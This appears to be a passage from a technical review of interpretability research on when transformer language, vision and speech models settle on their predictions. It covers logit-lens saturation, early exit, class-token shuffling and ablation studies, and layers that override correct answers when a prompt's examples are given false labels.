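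The later layers nevertheless discard information about simple visual properties. Mahaut and Baroni sorted images by properties such as colour warmth and edge density. In the early layers, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared such a property with it, compared with 15% by chance. In the classifiers, the share fell significantly in the later layers, presumably because details such as background colour stop mattering once the network has recognised the object. So the late layers of a classifier may change a state considerably without changing the answer, and a probe or similarity measure would detect this change even though top-choice agreement would not.

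One model in the comparison, iGPT, reverses the usual order. OpenAI trained this transformer to predict the next pixel of an image, much as GPT-2 predicts the next token. Its middle layers group pictures by content best, though still weakly, and its late layers lose that grouping. A pixel depends more on its neighbours than on whether the picture shows a dog, so the late layers have to represent local detail again instead of content. Class information in the middle of a vision model is therefore an early version of the final prediction only if the model's task is to predict the class.

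Accuracy could also rise late because the layers have different weights and each stores the class in its own way, even if the network decides on the class earlier. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) describes a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. Its ImageNet accuracy stays low when it stops early and rises sharply after about six steps. Differences between layers' weights can't explain this rise, but the class information could still be present earlier in a form that the head can't decode.

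Because the attention heads are the same at every step, the researchers could also track where each one attends. They measured how often the class token's strongest attention falls on the object. For the best head, this was most frequent around the middle of the run and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. The network seems to locate the object before classifying it.

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) measures the angle between each hidden state and its final version, without using the output head. For both class and image tokens, the cosine similarity follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near 1. The curve must end at exactly 1 because the last state is compared with itself, so only the levelling-off before the end is evidence of early convergence. Even a small remaining angle can matter a great deal when the head has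 to distinguish two breeds of dog.

### Reading more than class labels

The head can only match a hidden state to one or more of its 1,000 classes. This worked surprisingly well for the image tokens in Joseph's cat picture, where the patches on the cat read out as "cat" and those on the toilet as "toilet", although nobody had trained the network to segment images. In other pictures, the middle of a green apple read out as "bagel" and a group of children as "abaya". Joseph points out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The head has no label for most of these, so it can't show whether the network already represents "bird" or "wing".

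Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, therefore decoded hidden states into pictures rather than labels. They used a 48-layer image encoder, a version of the vision transformer CLIP, whose output normally goes to an image generator. They applied an earlier method, the Diffusion Lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state to the generator instead, much as the logit lens passes one to the output head. For the eight ImageNet photographs they tried, the generated pictures began to resemble the original only around layer 30, a relative depth of 0.63. In text encoders, the same method had produced meaningful pictures from the first layer.

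This may be another sign that vision models converge late, or the generator may be unable to use a state from layer 15 because it learned to generate images from final states. The logit lens has the same weakness.

The Diffusion Lens also did poorly on single attention heads, many of which produced similar pictures that had little to do with the input. Takatsuki and colleagues developed the Diffusion Steering Lens to isolate what one head contributes directly. They run the encoder on random noise and on the real image, and record the head's output in both runs, $x^*$ and $x$. They then exaggerate the difference:

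$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$$

with $\alpha$ set to 100. All later attention and feed-forward outputs stay at their values from the noise run, so they can't react to the change. Whatever the generator then draws should come from that one head. With this method, a head in layer 36 already produced a picture close to the original photograph.

In one test of the pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted an object such as a flower onto the photographs and used a separate vision-language model to pick out the heads whose pictures showed it. Removing these heads moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the photograph without the flower, and did so more effectively than removing the same number of other heads chosen at random from the same layers. The pictures therefore contain some real information about what the heads do. But contributions from early layers remained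 hard to visualise, and the researchers warn that the steering may alter what a head represents and that the generator can add its own details.

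## One measure applied to GPT-2 XL, ViT-L/16 and Whisper

Studies of language models and studies of vision models mostly use different measures, so the depths they report are hard to compare. Lioubashevski and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL, the image classifier ViT-L/16 and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large, and recorded saturation layers in all three.

Whisper has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time while attending to the encoder's output. The researchers read only the decoder's 32 layers, because they didn't expect the encoder's states to mean anything when projected onto words.

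### First choice, second choice, third choice

The study asks what a network does after its top choice has settled. To find out, the researchers extended the saturation layer to lower ranks. If $r_k(l)$ is the token in place $k$ of the readout at layer $l$, then the saturation layer for place $k$ is

$$l^k = \min\{\,l : r_k(l') = r_k(L)\ \text{for all}\ l' \ge l\,\}$$

In one GPT-2 XL example, "toy" is the top prediction from layer 44 onward, "ball" is second from layer 45 and "ribbon" is third from layer 46.

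The data were 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles, 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 recordings of people reading audiobooks. In all three models, the top choice tended to settle first, then the second choice, and so on. The order held through the fifth choice in GPT-2 XL but only through the third in Whisper. The researchers suspect that Whisper's encoder disrupts the order, since every decoder layer receives information from it.

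"In order" is a tendency here, and not a very strong one. For each input, the researchers compared all pairs of places and computed

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in order} - \text{pairs tied or out of order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

GPT-2 XL's average of 0.187 means that about 59% of the pairs were in order.

| Model | Average τ | Inputs with τ above 0 | Classifier accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
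| GPT-2 XL | 0.187 | 67% | 91.4% | 20% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.149 | 59% | 63.8% | 20% |
| Whisper-large | 0.210 | 64% | 52.7% | 25% |
| GPT-2 XL with random weights | 0.082 | 49% | 86.1% | 33.3% |

When the researchers shuffled the saturation layers of each input 1,000 times, no shuffle of the GPT-2 XL data scored as high as the real sequence. But part of the order follows from the definition of saturation. If "ball" overtakes "toy" for first place, second place changes too, so the second choice can rarely settle before the first. It can do so only if the third token jumps to the top and the old leader drops to third. Shuffling ignores this constraint, so the comparison makes the order look more surprising than it is.

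The last two columns of the table concern an explanation proposed by Lioubashevski and colleagues. They think the network works on one place in the ranking at a time, determining the top choice before switching to the second. To test this, they trained a classifier to tell from a single hidden state which place would settle next. They balanced the training data so that the classifier couldn't infer the answer from the layer number alone. It had five places to choose from in GPT-2 XL and ViT-L/16, four in Whisper and three in the untrained network, which is why the chance levels differ. With random vectors instead of hidden states, it did about as well as guessing.

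These accuracies may be too high. A token's hidden states at layers 30 and 31 are usually very similar and usually belong to the same class. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier can succeed by recognising the token. The paper describes an ordinary five-fold split and doesn't mention keeping all of a token's layers in the same fold. The random vectors contained no such near-copies, so this control couldn't have exposed the problem.

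Rankings can only change in jumps, so gradual changes in score can produce the sharp transitions that Lioubashevski and colleagues also present as a challenge to the idea that layers gradually refine a prediction. If the score of "toy" rises by the same small amount at every layer while the score of "ball" stays constant, "toy" takes the lead at one particular layer. Each layer's update also shifts the scores of all tokens at once, so a network's top choices could become fixed in order without the network processing them separately.

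Whether a prediction is near-final depends partly on the lower ranks, because language models often pick the next token at random according to their probabilities, so the second and third choices also affect the text. The researchers point out that anyone who removes layers and checks only the top choice can mistake necessary computation for redundancy.

The evidence that lower-ranked choices are meaningful once they settle comes from positions where GPT-2 XL's top choice was wrong. At those positions, the second choice was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% if it settled in the last layer. The contexts may explain this difference as well as the model's computation does. Some sentences leave only two plausible words, and in those the second choice would probably both settle early and often be right.

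### How early does the top choice settle?

The paper doesn't report a typical saturation layer for any of the three models, which is needed to judge whether predictions are near-final midway. It analyzes only inputs whose top choice settles within the first 85% of the network, so that enough layers remain to study afterwards. The cutoff is layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, layer 20 of 24 in ViT-L/16 and layer 27 of 32 in Whisper. The paper's own "toy" example settles at layer 44, too late to be included. The paper doesn't report how many inputs the cutoff removed.

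The other two examples in the paper settle at layers 25 and 40. All three settle in the second half of the network, at relative depths from 0.52 to 0.92. But they are illustrations, and the researchers picked two of them because they were far apart.

The appendix gives a more indirect clue, the range of layers that supplied training data for the classifier:

| Model | Layers used | Relative depth of the first |
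|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23–40 of 48 | 0.48 |
| ViT-L/16 | 16–21 of 24 | 0.67 |
| Whisper-large | 29–32 of 32 | 0.91 |

The paper states that every layer in the range contributed equally to every class. If so, layer 23 of GPT-2 XL must have supplied states in which the top four places had already settled, which means that some of the model's predictions settle before the midpoint. These predictions need not be common, because the 6,000 training examples, divided among 18 layers and five classes, come to about 67 per combination, and the researchers had 60,000 tokens to draw from.

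Rare early cases are easier to find among 60,000 tokens than among 5,000 images, so the last column doesn't reliably show that language is earliest and speech latest. The Whisper figures also don't fit the paper's filter. If every top choice had settled by layer 27, no state at layers 29 to 32 could belong to the first class, yet the paper reports 52% classifier accuracy for that class. Perhaps the researchers didn't apply the filter there, or they numbered the layers differently.

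CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels on a side, and its classes include "horse" and "deer", for which the ImageNet head of ViT-L/16 has no simple label. The measure is still valid because saturation doesn't depend on the correct answer. But when no label fits a picture well, the top prediction may switch between poor ones until a later layer than it would on a typical ImageNet photograph. Because of this and the missing late cases, the study is a poor guide to how early vision transformers reach their final prediction.

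### Injecting a settled state

Lioubashevski and colleagues tested the idea of a switch with an intervention. In GPT-2 XL it went like this:

1. Run the model on a news article, store every hidden state and find the saturation layer at each position.
2. Choose two positions, no more than 40 tokens apart, that have the same final prediction but settle at least ten layers apart. In the paper's example, the model predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the". The prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the".
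3. Run the model again, but give layer 26 at "the" the output of layer 25 at "wanted" as its input.
4. Check whether "artist" now settles at layer 26 instead of layer 40.
5. Repeat this with states from each of the five layers before and after layer 25, always inserting the state into the following layer.

The researchers did this for 200 pairs of positions from five articles. States from before the saturation layer almost never made the prediction settle where they were inserted, while states from the saturation layer or later did so in a high percentage of cases. The plotted results form a step, which the researchers interpret as a sign that something in the model's state changes abruptly at saturation and stays changed.

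They found similar steps for 200 pairs of images in ViT-L/16 and 200 pairs of positions in Whisper's transcripts. For these two models, they required a gap of only five layers and tried three layers on either side. They also dropped the requirement that pairs share a context, since each image stands alone and the transcripts are too short. In Whisper, the effect kept growing after the saturation layer, so the change was less abrupt.

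The pairs make the result hard to interpret. The final prediction at both positions is "artist", and the researchers chose an inserted state that already ranks "artist" first. The prediction may therefore come from the inserted state itself. The remaining layers are unlikely to change it, since they would have arrived at "artist" anyway.

Replacing the whole hidden state also leaves very little of the original run at "the". From layer 26 onward, the model processes the state from "wanted" and attends to much the same preceding text in the same article. This nearly repeats the run at "wanted", where "artist" is known to keep its lead from layer 25. In the image version, the later layers attend to a different picture, but one the network assigns to the same class.

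A step at the saturation layer also follows almost directly from the definition of saturation, so one would expect it whether or not there is a switch. The layer just before saturation ranks some other token first, and a state from several layers earlier would have to settle on "artist" immediately after its insertion, although it needed several more layers to do so in its own run.

The researchers deliberately chose pairs with the same answer, because conflicting answers could confound the result. But conflicting answers would also have helped show whether the inserted state carries an answer or only a signal to stop. Suppose a state settled on "artist" is inserted at a layer where "piano" leads, in a position that would otherwise end on "music". The final prediction should be "artist" if the state carries an answer, and "piano" if it is only a stop signal. Separating the two effects would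 require inserting only the part of the state that the classifier uses to recognise a settled choice and leaving the rest unchanged. Another control would use states in which "artist" leads only temporarily. If these worked as well as settled ones, the switch would not be needed to explain the result.

In the experiment with "artist", the final output is the same with and without the intervention, so the experiment can't show that the early answer influences the output. It can show only that the later layers don't change that answer. The patching experiment by Gupta and colleagues, which moved states between a sentiment task and multiple-choice questions, avoided this problem because the two runs had different answers.

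### Order without training

Even in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, whose predictions are meaningless, the first four choices tended to settle in order. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that this order is intrinsic to the transformer architecture.

A simpler mechanism could produce it. Csordás and colleagues note that before training, the updates from all layers have the same expected size, because normalisation brings each layer's input to a standard scale. Later updates therefore change the direction of the growing sum less. The researchers don't apply this to saturation, but it's easy to work out an idealised case. Suppose that the hidden state is a sum of updates that all have length $u$ and point in unrelated directions. After $l$ layers, its length is about $u\sqrt{l}$, and its cosine similarity to the final state is

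$$\cos(h_l, h_L) \approx \frac{l\,u^2}{u\sqrt{l}\cdot u\sqrt{L}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{L}}$$

The similarity is 0.71 halfway through the network and 0.92 at 85% of the depth. The readout stabilizes with depth even though no layer computes anything useful.

This explains why rankings settle, and the gaps between scores can explain why the top settles first. In a large set of random scores, the highest ones are the furthest apart. If 50,257 scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the first and second is about twice the gap between the second and third, and three times the gap between the third and fourth. As the relative size of the updates shrinks, the widest gap is the first they can no longer reverse. Together with the constraint from the definition, this would give roughly the reported order without any tasks or switches.

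The average τ is more than twice as high in the trained GPT-2 XL (0.187) as in the untrained one (0.082). This could be because the model learns to work in a particular order during training, or because trained models produce wider gaps between the scores of their top predictions, which they must do whenever they are confident about the next word.

In an untrained network, as in a trained one, the top prediction stops changing at some layer, even though the untrained network has learned nothing on which to base a decision. This is a problem for anyone who treats saturation as a decision. A study that reports early saturation in a trained model should therefore compare it with the same model before training. Lioubashevski and colleagues do not distinguish saturation from a decision in their summary for lay readers, which describes a model that has "settled on its most likely prediction".

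### Stopping early

If a prediction really is final at some layer, the network could stop there and save the remaining computation. This makes early exit a practical test of convergence. Lioubashevski and colleagues used their classifier for this purpose and let GPT-2 XL stop at the first layer that the classifier assigned to the second choice. They compared it with two existing rules. One stops when the probability of the top choice is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and the other when a layer barely changes the direction of the hidden state. At each rule's most accurate setting, the results were:

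| Stopping rule | Next-word accuracy | Speed-up | Layers used on average (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 40.0% | 1.185 | about 41 |
| Gap between the top two | 35.9% | 1.126 | about 43 |
| Similarity of successive states | 37.5% | 1.003 | about 48 |

The last column is 48 divided by the speed-up. In practice, even the best rule stops only after about 84% of the network has run, far past the middle.

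Stopping sooner lowers accuracy. At its fastest setting, the similarity rule used about 32 layers, two thirds of the network, and got 25.6% of the words right, nearly a third fewer than the 37.5% at its slowest setting. No setting came close to stopping halfway. A better rule might lose less accuracy, because this one depends on the whole hidden state, which can nearly stop changing before the right word becomes the top prediction.

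The researchers claim in their lay summary that early stopping saves computation "without sacrificing accuracy". The paper plots the full network's accuracy but doesn't state it in the text. The similarity rule's accuracy is a rough guide to it, since at a speed-up of 1.003 the rule skips only about one layer for every seven tokens. Oddly, a rule that stops seven layers sooner is more accurate than the similarity rule, and the paper doesn't discuss why. The last layers might sometimes replace a correct word with a wrong one, or the few exits that the similarity rule makes might be very bad ones. These figures measure accuracy rather than agreement with the final prediction.

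The speed-up is measured in layers, not time. The researchers still computed all 48 layers for every token, so that later tokens could attend to complete hidden states. A model that stopped at layer 30 would have no hidden states at layers 31 to 48 for later tokens to attend to. One remedy is to copy the last computed state into the missing layers, and the researchers cite earlier work that found this hardly affects performance.

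### Training a network to answer sooner

Training can make earlier exits possible. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang and colleagues did this for the DeiT-S vision transformer by counting the output head's error at every layer during training. They report a speed-up of 1.36 on ImageNet, defined as the number of layers divided by the average exit layer, so the network still used about 8.8 of its 12 layers per image on average.

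All the exits share one output head. Giving each layer its own head raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%, with a speed-up of 1.42. Sharing the head saves many more parameters in language models, because each additional head needs a row for every token in the vocabulary. Separate heads would increase the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, from 117 million parameters to 542 million.

The researchers also used the procedure to fine-tune two pretrained language models. BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify sentences, became more accurate at all 12 layers. The small GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, had more early saturation and lower perplexity at its intermediate layers than a copy fine-tuned in the usual way. Its shallower layers could also generate more coherent and varied text. So training can make a language model's predictions readable at earlier layers too.

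For the language models, though, fine-tuning may have changed the format of the middle layers more than their content. If layer 6 of GPT-2 already encoded a good prediction in a form that the model's head couldn't decode, fine-tuning could have made that prediction readable without making the model compute it any sooner. A tuned lens on the original model would help show whether the prediction was already there.

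The vision experiments give better evidence that the computation itself moved to earlier layers. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network with the new procedure, then kept only its first six or nine layers. These shortened networks were slightly more accurate on the training images than networks of the same size trained ordinarily from the start. The first six layers must therefore do at least as much of the computation as a complete six-layer network, which a change of format alone couldn't achieve.

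The ordinary networks in this comparison had six, nine or twelve layers, and accuracy kept rising to the last layer in all of them. They seem to spread the prediction over however many layers they have, so a prediction that arrives at layer 12 of 12 may not have needed 12 layers. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that Qwen models of different depths match best at the same relative depth.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, training the middle layers' states to point in the same direction as the last layer's. Similarity and accuracy at those layers improved only slightly. The researchers suspect that this objective makes the states alike without making them good at telling classes apart, whereas training each layer to classify does both.

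## Is the early class information in vision transformers used?

Linear probes can recover an image's class from the class token well before the last layer of a vision transformer, but the later layers may not depend on that information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions in the hidden state, so a probe's success doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any.

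### Shuffling class tokens

*Lab Note*, the January 2026 blog post that also measured class identifiability, describes a test of whether five models use this information. It runs 128 images through the network up to a chosen layer and then shuffles their class tokens. The class token from a picture of a dog might now sit beside the image tokens from a picture of a truck. The remaining layers run as usual. If they depend on the class information in that token, they should now get many images wrong. (A random shuffle returns one token to its own image on average, so more than 99% of the images get a token from another image.)

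Shuffling class tokens between images is a fairer test than deleting them. Every inserted token is normal for its layer, so the network isn't reacting to a strange input. Shuffling also preserves whatever all class tokens have in common, such as a fixed pattern that helps them collect information from the image tokens, and disturbs only what is specific to each image.

In all five models, the accuracy of probes on the class token rose gradually with depth, but shuffling did not reduce the network's own accuracy until the last layers. The author concludes that the network never uses the class information in the early class tokens. This is one person's blog post, without peer review, and it shows most results as curves without stating the values.

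The result would mean little if the classifier could get the class from somewhere else, and the five models differ in this respect:

| Model | Training | What the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | Class token |
| DeiT-B | Labelled images and the predictions of another network | Average of the class token and a "distillation token" |
| BEiT-B | Filling in hidden patches, then labelled images | Class token, depending on the settings |
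| DINOv2-B | Images without labels | Class token joined to the average image token |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Images paired with texts | Average image token |

In DeiT, for example, the distillation token could still supply the right class when the class token holds the wrong one. The post therefore repeats the test for DeiT and DINOv2 with the other source of class information switched off. With this control, shuffling at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance in every model except CLIP. The shuffling evidently works, and the class token in the other four models holds the answer by the last layer.

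CLIP is a special case because the classifier in this test doesn't use its class token. CLIP's normal output comes from that token, but the test used a version that averages the image tokens instead, with only a new classifier trained on top. Shuffling the class token had little effect at any layer, as one would expect whether or not it held an early answer. This version's accuracy was poor, and a probe on the last layer's class token did better. The CLIP result therefore reflects the choice of classifier more than how CLIP works.

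For the other models, "never uses" is a little too strong. Accuracy measures only whether the top choice is correct, so if a wrong class token lowered the probability of "truck" from 90% to 60%, the network would still be right. The dog's class information also stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it, so the late updates from the truck's image tokens must be strong enough to outweigh it.

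The measurements in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with strong late updates. In DINOv2, the class token changes direction most sharply near the end and settles only in the last phase. When the researchers slightly perturbed hidden states, the states tended to move back towards their original path. The same perturbation to the class token changed its final direction more when applied late, possibly just because fewer layers remained to correct it.

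### The answer comes from the image tokens

The shuffling test also shows where the network gets its answer. Suppose the network continues from layer 6 with the class token from a dog picture and the image tokens from a truck picture, and answers "truck". Replacing the truck picture's class token did not change its answer. But this is also a run on the dog picture with all the image tokens replaced, and that changed the answer from "dog" to "truck". So at that depth, the image tokens determine the answer, and later layers write it into the class token.

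The test therefore can't show that vision transformers lack a usable early answer. It would give the same result whether the image tokens already favoured "truck" at layer 6 or represented only wheels and windows that later layers combine. The post leans towards the view that the network mainly makes the image tokens separate the classes well, whatever class token they are paired with.

Probes suggest that the image tokens are a better place to look for an early prediction than the class token. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, ordinary image tokens contained more class information on average than the class token. The class token contained more only in the final layers.

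Class information in an image token needn't be important either. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scores the patches of an image by how closely their hidden states match the class token, using a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Background patches had the highest scores. Yet masking more than half of the patches in the input image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, slightly raised accuracy. The paper attributes this to information about the object spreading into the background. If so, masking the background removes only copies of that information and leaves the object's own patches. However, the masking happened before the first layer, so the network may have reached its answer differently than it does with the full image.

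A network can also learn to classify images without an early class token. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) trained the 12-layer DeiT-S on ImageNet several times, adding the class token at a different depth each time. Accuracy was 79.9% with the token present from the start, 80.0% when it was added after layer 2, 4 or 8, and 80.5% when it was added after layer 10. In another version, the image tokens stopped changing after layer 10, and the last two layers updated only the class token. Accuracy was 80.3%, so two layers were enough to extract the class from the finished image tokens.

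The differences between these versions are small, which shows that an early class token isn't necessary. But each version is a newly trained network, so the comparison doesn't show that a network with an early class token doesn't use it.

Class information may build up in the class token as a by-product, even if the network doesn't need it there. Each layer applies the same weights to every token, so a layer that helps the image tokens gather evidence about the class may do the same for the class token. Touvron and colleagues see this sharing as a conflict, because the same weights have to guide attention between patches and summarise the image for the classifier. Networks do treat the two kinds of token differently, however. According to *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), the normalisation before attention brings the similarity between class and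 image tokens close to zero, and some dimensions of the hidden state serve only one kind. The by-product explanation is therefore plausible but far from established.

### Counting squares and rectangles

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tested class tokens and image tokens separately. They fine-tuned a 12-layer ViT-B/32 to count one to ten black shapes in simple images. The shapes were squares filling one patch or rectangles filling three. The network counted them perfectly, including in images it hadn't seen.

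The researchers then removed one or more shapes from a copy of each image and moved hidden states from the model's run on one version to the same layer of its run on the other. The two versions have different correct answers, unlike the pairs in the injection experiment with GPT-2 XL and ViT-L/16.

By the middle layers, a probe on the class token recovered the number of shapes with over 90% accuracy. But swapping the class token between an image with two shapes and an image with one changed the predicted count only when the swap was made in the final layers. This agrees with the shuffling test, which used a different task and intervention.

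The image tokens behaved almost the opposite way. In the early layers, inserting the state of the missing shape raised the count from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, inserting the state of a shape that both images contain also changed the count. Since this added no new shape, the inserted state must have carried some information about the rest of the image it came from. Yet probes on these middle-layer states recovered the count poorly.

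With more shapes, the effect turned out to be incomplete (layers numbered from 1):

| Original image | Shapes left in the copy | Inserted states | Predicted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shapes | Rectangle | Rectangle | 1 → 2 at layers 8–9 |
| 3 shapes | Two squares | Both squares | 2 → 3 at layers 7–10 |
| 4 shapes | Rectangle | Rectangle | 1 → 2 at layers 7–9, no change at layers 10–12 |
| 4 shapes | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 1 → 3 at layers 7–8, 1 → 2 at layer 9, no change at layers 10–12 |

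A rectangle from an image with four shapes raised the count to 2, not 4. Its state may represent only that there are other shapes, or it may represent a larger number while the remaining image tokens, which still come from the image with one shape, lower the answer. The experiment with one and two shapes couldn't have revealed this, because "one more" and "two in total" give the same answer there. Huang and Chang report that the pattern holds generally across the 20 pairs of images they tried.

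In the final layers, probes on the object tokens recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens no longer affected the prediction. A swap at the last layer can't affect it, because no attention step remains to carry the change to the class token. But that doesn't explain why the rectangle had lost its influence at layers 10 and 11 in the example with four shapes.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention reads from the object tokens in the middle layers and keeps writing to the class token until late in the network. They call this account preliminary, and it rests on one network and artificial images. But the experiment establishes that information in one token can be easy to decode yet have no effect on the answer, while another token in the same layers affects the answer but is hard to decode.

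### Which layers write CLIP's answer

A different intervention leaves the hidden states alone and changes only what the output receives from them. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used it on CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its class token's final state with text vectors for phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua". Leaving out normalisation, that final state is a sum:

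$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{Attention}_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{FeedForward}_l$$

The researchers replaced individual terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, but only in the final sum, so every later layer still received the original values. The drop in accuracy therefore measures a layer's direct effect on the output and excludes any effect through later layers.

Replacing all the feed-forward terms together lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points in three CLIP models. Replacing the attention terms also had little effect, except in the last four layers, where it made accuracy collapse. In the 24-layer ViT-L/14, what the first 20 layers add to the class token is therefore almost irrelevant to the output head.

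The ablation helps answer an objection to the shuffling test. When a class token is wrong, the later layers might compensate by collecting more from the image tokens than usual, which would keep accuracy intact even if the network normally relied on the early information. In the ablation, the later layers receive normal states and have nothing to compensate for, yet the early contributions are still dispensable. The early layers could still matter by influencing how the class token collects information later, which the ablation doesn't test.

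In CLIP, later layers compensate for some changes to earlier ones. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, replaced the outputs of all feed-forward neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer model with their averages. Accuracy was 52.3% when the later layers could react to the change, but 29.6% when the researchers removed only the neurons' contribution through later attention steps and kept everything else fixed. They attribute the difference to "self-repair" by the later layers. A network may therefore normally use some information even if removing it leaves accuracy intact.

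The same experiments show that direct effects understate the role of the feed-forward steps, which hardly affect CLIP's output directly but affect it a great deal through later attention steps. This indirect effect is largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention steps that directly contribute most of the output.

CLIP also depends more on the direct contributions of its last few layers than some other vision transformers do. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) replaced the direct contributions of more and more layers, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell to zero once they had replaced those of the last few layers. In four models trained on ImageNet, including DeiT, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after they had replaced those of more than half the layers.

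These curves also show how early the output head can find an answer. If every layer after $l$ contributes only its average, the head receives

$$h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[F_k(h_{k-1})\big]$$

Apart from normalisation, this is the logit lens with a constant correction, like the one Belrose and colleagues used as a step towards the tuned lens. In the ImageNet models, the corrected lens still classifies some images correctly several layers before the end, while in CLIP and DINOv2 it classifies almost none correctly until the last few layers. DINO, one of the ImageNet models, learned without labels, so labels alone can't explain the difference.

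DeiT classifies some images correctly without the last layers' contributions. In the shuffling test, it also classifies nearly as many images correctly as usual when the earlier class token is wrong. These results could both occur if the layers contribute overlapping information, which is how Balasubramanian and colleagues explain the gradual decline. The early class information in DeiT would then be usable, but the late layers would supply enough on their own.

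### Is the class token the reason?

In both language models and vision transformers, the position that produces the output first collects information from other positions and only later determines the answer by itself. In the patching experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a state inserted into a language model after a middle layer determined which answers were possible, but an earlier insertion made little difference. Shuffling the class token early in a vision transformer also makes little difference.

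Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, looked for the point where this collecting ends. They asked three 32-layer language models for the capitals of 194 countries and replaced the hidden states at all positions except the current one with noise. This reduced accuracy almost to chance in the early layers but did no harm in roughly the last 30% of the layers. They also replaced the hidden state at "Italy" with the one at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came before the last third of the network and "Rome" if it came later.

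The point varied considerably with the task. On sums of single-digit numbers, a language model trained for mathematics tolerated the noise only in the last 10% of its layers. When the researchers instead removed the attention steps from the upper layers, the model never did better than chance. On questions about a paragraph of text, two of the three general models never fully recovered from the noise, no matter how late it was added.

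The object tokens in the counting network lost their influence after layer 9 or 10 of 12, a relative depth of 0.75 to 0.83. This falls between the language model results for capitals and for sums, so the class token's late takeover may not be specific to images.

The class token's role explains more than modality does. In the middle layers of the counting network, swapping an object token changed the answer, but swapping the class token didn't. Both tokens came from the same network and images, so modality can't account for the difference. The class token starts with no information about the image, and only its final state reaches the output head. In a language model, later positions can use a position's intermediate states, so training favors making those states useful. Shuffling the class token in a language model that has one, such as BERT, would allow a cleaner comparison, but none of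 these studies did so.

Even without the class token, though, the information that can be read from a model wouldn't be a reliable guide to what the model uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines the last position of a prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts images. At layer 8 of 36, a probe on the full state always distinguished prompts containing a navigation problem from those containing a logic problem. Even single directions chosen at random separated the two with 82.5% accuracy on average. The direction that strongly affected the model's behaviour separated them with only 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

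## Answers that later layers replace

Later layers can also replace a clear answer from a middle layer. This is unremarkable in cases like Pythia's, where later layers replace early answers that are just frequent words, such as "the", with words that fit the context. Replacing a correct early answer is a more serious exception.

### Copying false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found cases where later layers replace an answer by giving language models misleading examples. Each prompt contains up to 40 labelled texts, followed by one for the model to label. In one condition every label is correct. In the other, the labels are consistently swapped, so every good film review might be labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive".

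Researchers tested 11 models on 14 datasets, with tasks such as recognising hate speech and sorting news by topic. They applied the logit lens at every layer and measured how often the resulting prediction was correct, after adjusting for the model's general preference for certain labels.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. Then the two conditions parted. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B it happened between layers 13 and 17 of 32, and in Pythia-6.9B at layer 9 of 32. After that, accuracy tended to keep rising with true examples but fell with false ones. (The researchers place the split where the gap reaches half its final size, so part of it opens earlier.)

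They then removed the late layers of three models, or only the attention or feed-forward steps in those layers:

| Model | Last layer left intact | False examples: full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention removed | Only late feed-forward removed | True examples: full model | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
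| GPT-2 XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the benefit of stopping early is clear in GPT-J, modest in GPT-2 XL and within the noise in GPT-NeoX. Stronger evidence for a general effect is that Llama-2-7B did better on all 14 datasets when it stopped after layer 19. But the best stopping layer differs between models, and if the researchers chose it after seeing the curves, the results somewhat overstate the benefit.

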